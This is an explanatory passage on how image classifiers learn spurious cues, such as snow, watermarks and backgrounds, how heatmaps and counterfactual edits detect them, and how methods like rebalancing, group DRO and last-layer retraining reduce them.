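Another kind, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the label's score among the pixels. It starts with the score and works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

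$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

*R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution to unit *j* from unit *i* in the previous layer. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 (invented numbers), the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The process ends at the pixels, whose scores add up to the label's original score.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map for an "animal" label highlights a person's face, the cause could be the face's colour, contrast or shape. A heatmap could therefore help to rule out the background as the cause, but it could not distinguish between the first two rows of the table.

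The best-known demonstration of such explanations uses huskies and wolves. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

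In one study, 27 graduate students saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same ten pictures again with explanations from LIME, a method that marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible basis for the predictions rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

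The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. It also does not show whether wolf classifiers usually learn to detect snow, though people have retold it as if it did. A 2017 article that Branwen quotes, for example, describes the snow rule as a network's accidental mistake.

### A horse classifier that used a caption

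Heatmaps have also revealed rules that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers who had used the collection for years had not noticed.

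The team confirmed the rule by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the older model's score for "horse" but hardly changed the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's label from "car" to "horse".

Studying thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to sort them. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and clusters those with similar patterns. Users choose which classes to examine first using a statistical measure of how well the clusters separate. Because SpRAy clusters heatmaps instead of images, two pictures that look different end up in the same cluster if the classifier used the same part of each.

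SpRAy found four clusters among the older model's horse pictures. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also showed that the neural network had learned to use image borders as evidence for "aeroplane". The network accepts only square images, so the software had added borders to other pictures, and those around aeroplanes were mostly plain blue. The team had missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

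### Cues that the user does not suspect

These successes depended on someone recognising what the heatmaps showed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who aren't looking for a particular cue. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class as a cue.

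To check whether a model used the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the predicted label switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if the label switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

The team then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model, so they marked the tag. They still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound model, even though it hardly used the tag. On dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one. A tag that stands out in a heatmap may therefore have little effect on the label.

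The methods did worse on the blurred background, which they could not mark reliably even when the researchers knew it was the cue. A heatmap also can't mark a tag in an image that has none, so a user who looks only at images without the cue will not see it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median score of 4. Those who also saw explanations but had no warning about possible cues gave it a 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. People with heatmaps gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4, whether or not they had been warned. Only people who had been warned and saw explanations from a method called TCAV rejected the faulty model, giving it a median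 score of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. Researchers' discovery of the blue borders with SpRAy is one example that supports this argument, but they searched the heatmaps of a whole dataset in which the cue was common, and then tested their suspicion by changing the images.

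### Looking at internal features

TCAV, the method that helped the warned participants, analyzes a network's internal features instead of an image's pixels. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes. TCAV finds the direction in which the internal features change when the concept is present, then measures whether shifting the features in that direction raises the score for a class. Unlike a heatmap, it can test the effect of a property that has no fixed place in the image.

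In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. It was less reliable at detecting the blurred background. When the user tested only other concepts, such as the medical signs that doctors look for, the results for the faulty and sound models were too similar to raise suspicion. TCAV can therefore help a user check a cue they already suspect, but it is unlikely to reveal an unsuspected one.

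Engineers can also start the search from the network's internal features, as when Singla and Feizi found that one feature for "band aid" responded to fingers. Sparse autoencoders extend this idea by re-expressing those features as a much longer list, with only a few active for any one image, in the hope that a person can name what each one represents. Engineers don't have to think of the cue beforehand, but someone still has to interpret each feature correctly. A feature that is active on dark faces might respond to skin tone or to low contrast, so engineers would still need to change one without the other to find out which.

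### One edited photograph

Counterfactual images, in which one feature of a picture is changed, can help test which rule causes an error. AlgorithmWatch found that Google Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a hand-held thermometer, which looks somewhat like a pistol, as "gun". It labelled a similar picture of a light-skinned person as "electronic device". These were two different photographs, so anything that differed between them could have caused the different labels. AlgorithmWatch also edited a single picture. Kayser-Bril reports that Google Vision labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun", and the same hand with a light overlay as "tool".

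The pose, the background and the shape of the thermometer did not change in the edited picture, so they cannot explain why the label changed. The edit does not show that the classifier associates dark skin with guns in general, because the overlay changed the contrast between hand and thermometer as well as the colour of the skin. The scores for "gun" and "tool" may also have been nearly equal, in which case almost any small edit could have switched the label. Putting an equally strong overlay on the background instead of the hand would have tested that.

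Google's Tracy Frey apologised for the result but said Google's investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*. Google published no error rates, so the errors could still have been more common with dark skin. In *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, Kayser-Bril points out that the scarcity of hand-held thermometers in most training sets probably contributed too. Google responded by showing the label "gun" only when the software's confidence score was very high, which would reduce such errors whatever their cause.

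To measure an effect of skin tone, researchers need many edited pairs and must count the label changes in both directions. Suppose they edit 200 photographs of hands holding thermometers (invented numbers). In 12 pairs the classifier labels only the darker version "gun", and in three it labels only the lighter version "gun". If skin tone made no difference, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 12 or more going towards the darker hand would be about 2%. This would be fairly good evidence of an effect, but one limited to a small share of the pictures.

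### Changing skin tone alone

The *Gender Shades* results raised the same question on a larger scale, because comparing groups could not show whether skin tone caused the services' errors on darker-skinned women. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a close copy of the *Gender Shades* collection, containing 1,204 portraits. The August 2018 version of IBM's service was right for 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned ones.

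The team edited the photographs in a colour format that stores brightness separately from hue. Light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so the team could change skin tone by adjusting only that value. They used a quick method that shifted the brightness of the whole picture by a fixed amount and a slower one that gave more realistic results.

Lightening the pictures of the 212 darker-skinned women corrected only five of the service's errors with the quick method and nine with the realistic one. Darkening the pictures of 296 lighter-skinned women led to no new errors with the quick method and two with the realistic one. The team concluded that skin type has a minimal effect.

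That may slightly understate the edit's effect. At 82.5% accuracy, the service misclassified about 37 of the 212 women, so the realistic edit corrected up to a quarter of the errors. But it would close only about a quarter of the 16-point gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women, so something else must account for the rest.

The team next tested whether hair length explained the errors, because 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. IBM's service was right for 75% of the darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. But accuracy was still lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women with hair of the same length. The team also built classifiers that used only the face, with the hair cropped out, and these still did worse on darker-skinned women. One was right for 66% of them and 81%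 of the lighter-skinned women.

The cropping experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but it does not show that IBM's service ignored hair, because the classifiers in the experiment were different models. Muthukumar and colleagues then used an explanation method that searches for the smallest part of a picture that is enough for a label. For women, it picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with make-up. The team suggests that differences in these features between ethnic groups cause the gap, but they did not test this by editing lips or make-up.

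In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) varied several traits at once, using an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. The faces in each set combined light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance, and were otherwise as similar as possible. Five people rated every face on each trait, and the team used these ratings instead of assuming that the generator had produced the intended traits. They removed unrealistic and ambiguous faces, and those of children and teenagers, leaving 5,335 images.

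They tested two gender classifiers of their own. On the portraits of members of parliament, both did worst on darker-skinned women, like the commercial services. On the artificial faces, changing skin tone had no consistent effect. The team estimated the influence of each trait with a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each *x*ⱼ is 1 if a face has a certain trait, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 if not. The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the log-odds of an error when that trait is present and the others stay the same. This coefficient was large for facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age, but negligible for skin colour. Errors were more common for women with short hair than for women with longer hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend adding training photographs of short-haired women and long-haired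 men of all races. Someone relying on the group comparison would add photographs of dark-skinned women instead.

Unwanted changes to the faces weaken this result. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not seem to make men harder to classify. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and hidden some of the effect of skin tone.

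The two studies used different methods, but both found that skin tone explains less of the gap than the group comparison suggested. Both teams worked for companies with a stake in the answer, IBM and Amazon, which sold services that had done badly in these audits. The findings also apply only to classifying gender. But in AlgorithmWatch's test of the "Animal" label, darkening a cartoon character's skin was enough to change the result.

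### Edits made by image generators

Newer image generators can change a person within a full scene. Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, used Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, mechanics and pilots. They then had the model repaint the person in each picture four times, as Black, Caucasian, East Asian and Indian, while keeping the background. They tested three versions of CLIP and a similar model, FLAVA, on the resulting 24,000 images.

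The models were right at least 92% of the time with an easy list of ten occupations, and they treated the four versions almost alike. When the listed jobs were closely related, accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for the Black versions than for the Caucasian ones, and 3.2 points lower for the East Asian and Indian versions. Two of the CLIP models labelled Black chefs "line cook" about twice as often as Caucasian chefs.

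Because the background stayed the same, the cause must be something about the person. But the generator repainted the whole person, including the clothes, and sometimes changed the apparent gender. When the team specified the gender in a smaller set, the models ranked in the same order of consistency. That reduces the concern about gender, but the models could still be responding to clothing, for example if the generator gave Black chefs plainer jackets.

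In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in 48 real photographs of people at work. They used one of Google's Gemini image models to produce ten versions of each photograph, covering five racial categories and two genders. They then asked five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the people's income, education and approachability. When the models had to choose which of two versions earned more, they tended to favour men over women and often ranked Black women lowest. Both versions had the same clothes and background, so these could not explain the differences.

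The team also compared Gemini's answers on these edited images with its answers on an earlier set of ordinary photographs, using a score for how far the answers about each group differed from the overall pattern. For Black people, the score for salary estimates was 19.4 on the ordinary photographs and 3.9 on the edited ones, while the score for education estimates was 2.5 on the ordinary photographs and 4.9 on the edited ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different people and scenes, but it suggests that uncontrolled photographs can hide or exaggerate the effect of a face.

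Chen and colleagues checked the editing for side effects. On average, pixels in the face changed about six times as much as those outside it. But in 12.1% of the images, the facial expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. The team removed these images and repeated the test of which person would be more comfortable to approach, since a smile might matter most there. The ranking of the groups stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94. The edits changed skin tone and facial features together, so researchers can use them to separate the effect of the face from that of the scene, but not the effect of skin tone from that of face shape.

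### Searching for the change that flips the label

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the property to change, so they could have missed a cue they had not considered. This is a particular risk when a class has few training images, because properties with no connection to the class can match it by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a property that half of all images have, whatever their class. The probability that it is present in all *n* images of a rare class, or absent from all of them, is:

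$$2^{\,1-n}$$

An unrelated property has about a 6% chance of matching all the images if there are five, and about a 0.2% chance if there are ten. But photographs have many properties, and if we checked 1,000 unrelated ones, for example, about two would match all ten images by chance. Photographs of other classes can show that such a match is a coincidence, but only if enough of them have the property.

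Hackstein and Bender therefore let the classifier determine the edit. A program alters an image as little as it can until the label changes, and an expert then looks at the result. Suppose the label changes to "smiling". If the frown has become a smile, the classifier has used the right feature. If the frown is the same but the hair is different, the classifier has relied on a cue. Nobody has to guess the cue in advance, but the expert can recognise it only if the altered image shows it clearly. Hackstein and Bender used classifiers trained on better data in place of human experts, so their experiments did not test whether people can recognise the cues.

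## Whether changing the data or the training removes the rule

If a shortage of images or a misleading cue makes a classifier learn the wrong rule, removing that cause and retraining should produce a different rule. This kind of repair therefore also tests the explanation for the error. Blocking a label, as Google did with "gorilla", does not test the explanation because it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

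The most direct remedy for a shortage of photographs of a group is to collect more. In the chest X-ray experiments, raising women's share of the training set improved the results for women. How much this helps depends on how fast the group's error falls as its images increase. The new photographs also have to break the link between the cue and the class.

### Balancing the groups

Engineers who can't get more photographs can rebalance the ones they have. Subsampling discards images from the larger groups until every group matches the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the images but samples the small groups more often, so that each batch contains about equal numbers from every group. After either change, half the waterbirds the network sees in training are on land, and the background no longer predicts the label.

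Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table shows the worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
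|---|---|---|
| Average loss, all images | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Classes reweighted | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% |

Subsampling did best here, although it kept only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA portraits. The smallest group had the same number of images before and after, so the improvement cannot have come from extra examples of that group. Subsampling removed the link between cue and label and stopped the larger groups from dominating the loss. The gains were modest, 3.6 and 5.9 percentage points, and results for the same settings varied by one to four points between runs.

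The gains look small partly because average-loss training did so well. Sagawa and colleagues had measured its worst-group accuracy at 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA with standard settings. In the study by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, that accuracy fell by 15.6 points, averaged over these two datasets and two text datasets, when they chose the final model by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Model selection can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Sagawa and colleagues also tuned average-loss training by worst-group accuracy in one experiment and reached only 63.7% and 47.8%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also searched more settings, including the number of images in each batch.

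### Training for the worst group

Instead of changing the images, engineers can change the loss formula. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w\;\max_g\;L_g(w)$$

*L*<sub>g</sub> is the mean loss on the training images in group *g*. In average-loss training, the 56 images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in the mean. Here, the objective equals the mean loss on those 56 images whenever that group has the highest loss.

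Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight, *q*<sub>g</sub>, and adjusts it gradually. Each step takes an image from some group, calculates its loss ℓ, and makes two updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\,\eta_q \ell} \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,q_g\,\nabla \ell$$

Between the two updates, the algorithm rescales the group weights so that they add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, one has a loss of 2, the others each have a loss of 0.1, and η<sub>q</sub> is 0.1. If the losses stay the same while each group's weight is updated ten times, the weight of the high-loss group rises to 0.69. Its images then change the network's parameters much more at each step than images from the other groups do.

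With standard settings, group DRO left CelebA's worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, the same as average-loss training. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss, but the network had memorised the training portraits, so its loss was close to zero in every group and there was almost nothing left to correct. On Waterbirds, also with standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

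A strong penalty on large weights prevents the network from memorising every image, so it misclassifies some. Average-loss training then gives up accuracy on the rare group, so with this penalty it scored only 37.8% on CelebA's worst group. Group DRO with the same kind of penalty classified 93.4% of that group's training images and 86.7% of its test images correctly, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. The penalty alone lowered worst-group accuracy, and group DRO alone did not change it on CelebA.

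Memorisation still reduced test accuracy more for small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's loss, which raises the loss most for small groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

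Simple reweighting achieves most of this improvement. When Sagawa and colleagues searched a broader range of settings, reweighting reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 83.3% in CelebA, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found no clear difference between the two methods on these images. Stopping the large groups from dominating the loss seems to matter more than the method used.

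The repair also lowered average accuracy on CelebA, from 94.8% for average-loss training with standard settings to 93.5% for group DRO with the strong penalty. In 100,000 portraits with the training set's mix of groups, about 850 would show blond men. Better accuracy on those portraits would prevent about 390 errors, but total errors would still rise from 5,200 to 6,500. Gender helps to predict hair colour in portraits like these, so a classifier that relies on it less loses some useful evidence.

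### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a repair in 2022 that needs less computation. Engineers train a network in the usual way, freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this method assumes the earlier layers have learned the core feature but the last layer gives too much weight to the cue.

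*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 62.6% for average-loss training and 90.2% for last-layer retraining. Average accuracy was nearly the same for both, at 97.3% and 97.0%. On CelebA, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 80.7% but lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 90.6%.

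The last layer can only compute a weighted sum of the internal features it receives, so retraining it could not have raised accuracy so much unless those features already contained information about the birds themselves. For Waterbirds, then, much of the unwanted rule was in the final weighting. This result is compatible with gradient starvation, in which a network stops learning the core feature once the cue works, because networks for Waterbirds usually start from ImageNet training and so have features for birds before they are trained on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining shows that the core feature was available, but not whether the network learned it from the skewed data.

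### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Some of the errors that remain on Waterbirds after these repairs come from wrong labels in the dataset rather than from the classifier. Jo and colleagues point out that the dataset is known to label three species of landbird as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, so wrong labels accounted for more than a third of its remaining worst-group error.

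The wrong labels also distort the measurement of the shortcut. If a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird appears on a land background, the dataset counts it as a waterbird on land, the group in which the background misleads. A classifier that correctly calls it a landbird is marked wrong and appears to be following the background. Differences of two or three points between methods on the uncorrected dataset therefore mean little. However, there are far too few wrong labels to explain an accuracy of 60%.

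### Repairs that guess the groups

All these methods need somebody to label the groups. Just Train Twice is designed to avoid this by using a network's mistakes instead. Engineers train a first network briefly, so that it learns the cue but has not yet memorised the exceptions. The images it gets wrong should be mostly those on which the cue misleads. The engineers add copies of those images to the training set and train a second network on the result. In the settings that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried, the images were copied from four to 100 times.

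Results differ widely between studies. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained their networks from scratch and used no group labels, even to choose the final model. The table compares their worst-group accuracy with the other figures.

| Source | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, Just Train Twice |
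|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 83.8% | 47.7% | 81.5% |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 32.2% | 32.9% | 50.5% | 42.1% |

Just Train Twice gives a large improvement in the first row and none in the others. In the second row, average-loss training was tuned just as thoroughly and already performed about as well. In the third, settings such as how long to train the first network were chosen without group labels. The method doesn't need group labels for training, but it seems to need them for validation to succeed.

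A network's mistakes are also an unreliable way to identify the exceptions. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of scoring how difficult an image is. One score counts how often a network learns an image and then forgets it. On Waterbirds, this score picked out the exceptions with an average precision of 23.9%, against 4.7% for a random ranking. On a set of cat and dog photographs, it was only slightly better than a random ranking, at 35.9% against 30.4%. They also found that choosing difficult images could weaken the link between cue and label in the training set without reliably improving the resulting classifier's performance on its worst group.

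### Cues that balancing leaves in place

Balancing a training set removes only correlations between attributes that somebody has labelled. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but most of the men stand at barbecues and most of the women in kitchens. A classifier could still associate kitchens with women. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues cite *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) for the finding that simply balancing the genders does not remove a model's gender bias.

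Meister and colleagues measured how many such cues two standard photograph collections contain. They hid parts of the pictures and trained networks to tell whether the person had the label "male" or "female". An AUC of 50% would mean that what remained carried no information about gender. These are the results for COCO, the collection of everyday photographs:

| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
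| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| Only the background, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of the person's joints | 64.8% |
| A rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

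A picture's average colour, given as three numbers, was enough to predict better than chance whether it showed a man or a woman. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while pictures of women are more often close-ups. On average, women also took up 18% of the picture's area and men 13%. Balancing the numbers of men and women gave similar results. To remove every cue, engineers would have to match the pictures by colour, pose, size, background and objects at once, and they would soon run out of pictures that match.

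Deleting the cues from the images works no better. Meister and colleagues examined a method from the 2018 work that trains a network to blank out the pixels that reveal gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background, which may contain the objects that a classifier should recognise. They recommend accepting that the pictures differ and measuring results for each gender separately. Their experiments show that the cues exist, but not that a classifier trained for another task uses them. A cue with an AUC of 58% is also weak, so a network is unlikely to rely on it over a clear view of an object.

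A repair that works for a labelled group may still fail for some of its members. Jo and colleagues rearranged CelebA so that none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% with group DRO and from 80.7% to 50.3% with last-layer retraining. Giving more weight to portraits of blond men without glasses had taught the networks to recognise similar men, but much less about blond men in general.

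Jo and colleagues' own method reached 72.1%. During training, it shifts each image's internal features slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups. This makes the network less dependent on the exact examples it was trained on, but the remaining gap suggests that shifting features only partly substitutes for more varied photographs.

### Repairs with eight exceptions

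Research datasets usually have enough exceptions to work with, but hospitals and small companies may have only a handful. According to Delzer and Bender, independent comparisons such as Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard* (2023) have often given mixed results even on larger datasets. In some of these studies, average-loss training did as well as the special methods or better. Delzer and Bender tested several repairs under much harsher conditions. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each group of exceptions, and the validation sets had two images from each of these groups.

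The nine datasets included artificial pictures of squares, CelebA portraits, tissue slides from two hospitals, and microscope pictures of ovarian follicles. In the pictures of squares, the brightness of a small square defined the class, and the brightness of the background was the unintended cue. In one portrait task, pictures of smiling people usually had a bolder watermark. Size was a natural cue in the follicle pictures, because growing follicles are usually larger than early ones, although size does not define the stage. Before any repair, worst-group accuracy was below 10% in four of the nine datasets, even though most of the networks had labelled every training image correctly.

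Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent remedy. It starts with the kind of search Hackstein and Bender use, in which a program alters an image until the classifier's label changes and an expert judges the result. If only the watermark has changed and the person still isn't smiling, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label, as a new exception to the watermark rule. In these experiments the expert, or teacher, was a network trained on balanced data.

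The table shows worst-group accuracy for five of the datasets. The other methods received correct group labels. The "cue penalty" column shows results for a method that finds the cue's direction in the network's internal features and penalises the network for responding to it.

| Dataset | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Cue penalty | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
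| Smiling | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tissue slides | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterfactual images ranked first on six of the nine datasets and second on two by average accuracy over the four groups, Delzer and Bender's main measure. Bender had helped to devise the method, so the comparison is not fully independent. The method also used information that the others lacked, which came from the teacher's balanced data. Two of the other methods were at a further disadvantage, because group DRO was applied to networks that had already memorised their training images, and last-layer retraining reused images from the training set, although its inventors recommend new ones.

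Last-layer retraining failed on the squares for much the same reason that group DRO fails without a strong penalty. The network already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely moved. On the follicles, retraining used 372 images, and the network got 18% of them wrong, so there were errors to correct.

The counterfactual method also retrained only the last layer, but on many new exceptions, and it raised worst-group accuracy on the squares from 1.8% to 88.3%. Because these networks had started from random weights, their earlier layers must have learned the brightness of the small square from the skewed data, even though the original classifier almost ignored it. This supports the idea behind last-layer retraining more strongly than the Waterbirds result does, at least for a very simple core feature.

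The method clearly failed only on a second version of the tissue slides, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, because judging whether an altered slide looks right requires a specialist. Producing the images also took more computation than any other repair in the comparison.

When the team had no group labels, it tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. SpRAy worked reliably only for the squares. In the smiling task, just 20% of the portraits it placed in one small group belonged there, and for blond hair it produced no usable groups. It sometimes found other patterns instead, sorting some tissue slides by a black bar across the picture and the portraits by background colour. These may have been further cues that the researchers had not known about, but they had no labels to check this with.

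Because exceptions were scarce, it was also hard to tell which repair had worked. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both right, so about five out of 20 such classifiers will look perfect. The problem was worst for methods with many settings to tune. For one method that deletes the cue from a chosen layer, the first layer scored best on the validation images for blond hair in one version of the dataset, but the sixth scored best on the test images.

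### Classifiers that model the whole image

A more radical repair changes what the network learns to predict. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier estimates how probable the image would be for each label, then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li and colleagues built such classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise twice, once given the label "waterbird" and once given the label "landbird". The program then chooses the label that gives the smaller error.

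An ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background gives the right label. A diffusion model has to account for the bird as well, because every part of the picture affects its loss. If gradient starvation helps cause shortcuts, diffusion training should reduce them. Without using group labels, the diffusion models reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for average-loss training, and average accuracy rose from 88.8% to 96.8%. On slides from a hospital absent from the training data, their accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for average-loss training.

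The difference was smaller on CelebA, where the generative classifier reached 69.4% on the worst group and an ordinary classifier with balanced classes reached 68.9%. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network had 26 million, but making the ordinary networks larger did not help. Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from a component that had already learned from other data how to compress images. With a simpler component fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 61.7%, still almost twice that of average-loss training.

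Li and colleagues measured the gradients in a related experiment on online comments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from the majority of examples soon vanished, while in the generative one it did not shrink. In simulations with artificial data, however, the generative approach lost its advantage when the core feature became less reliable. It appears to rely most on whichever feature accompanies a class most consistently, which in some datasets could be the cue rather than the core feature.

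Each diffusion model took about three days to train on a single graphics processor. Using one to classify photographs is more demanding. To choose between two labels, the program tests 100 samples of noise with each, so it runs the network 200 times per photograph, while an ordinary classifier runs once. Li and colleagues call this amount of computation "impractically high". It grows with the number of labels, which would be a serious obstacle for a photo service that chooses among thousands.
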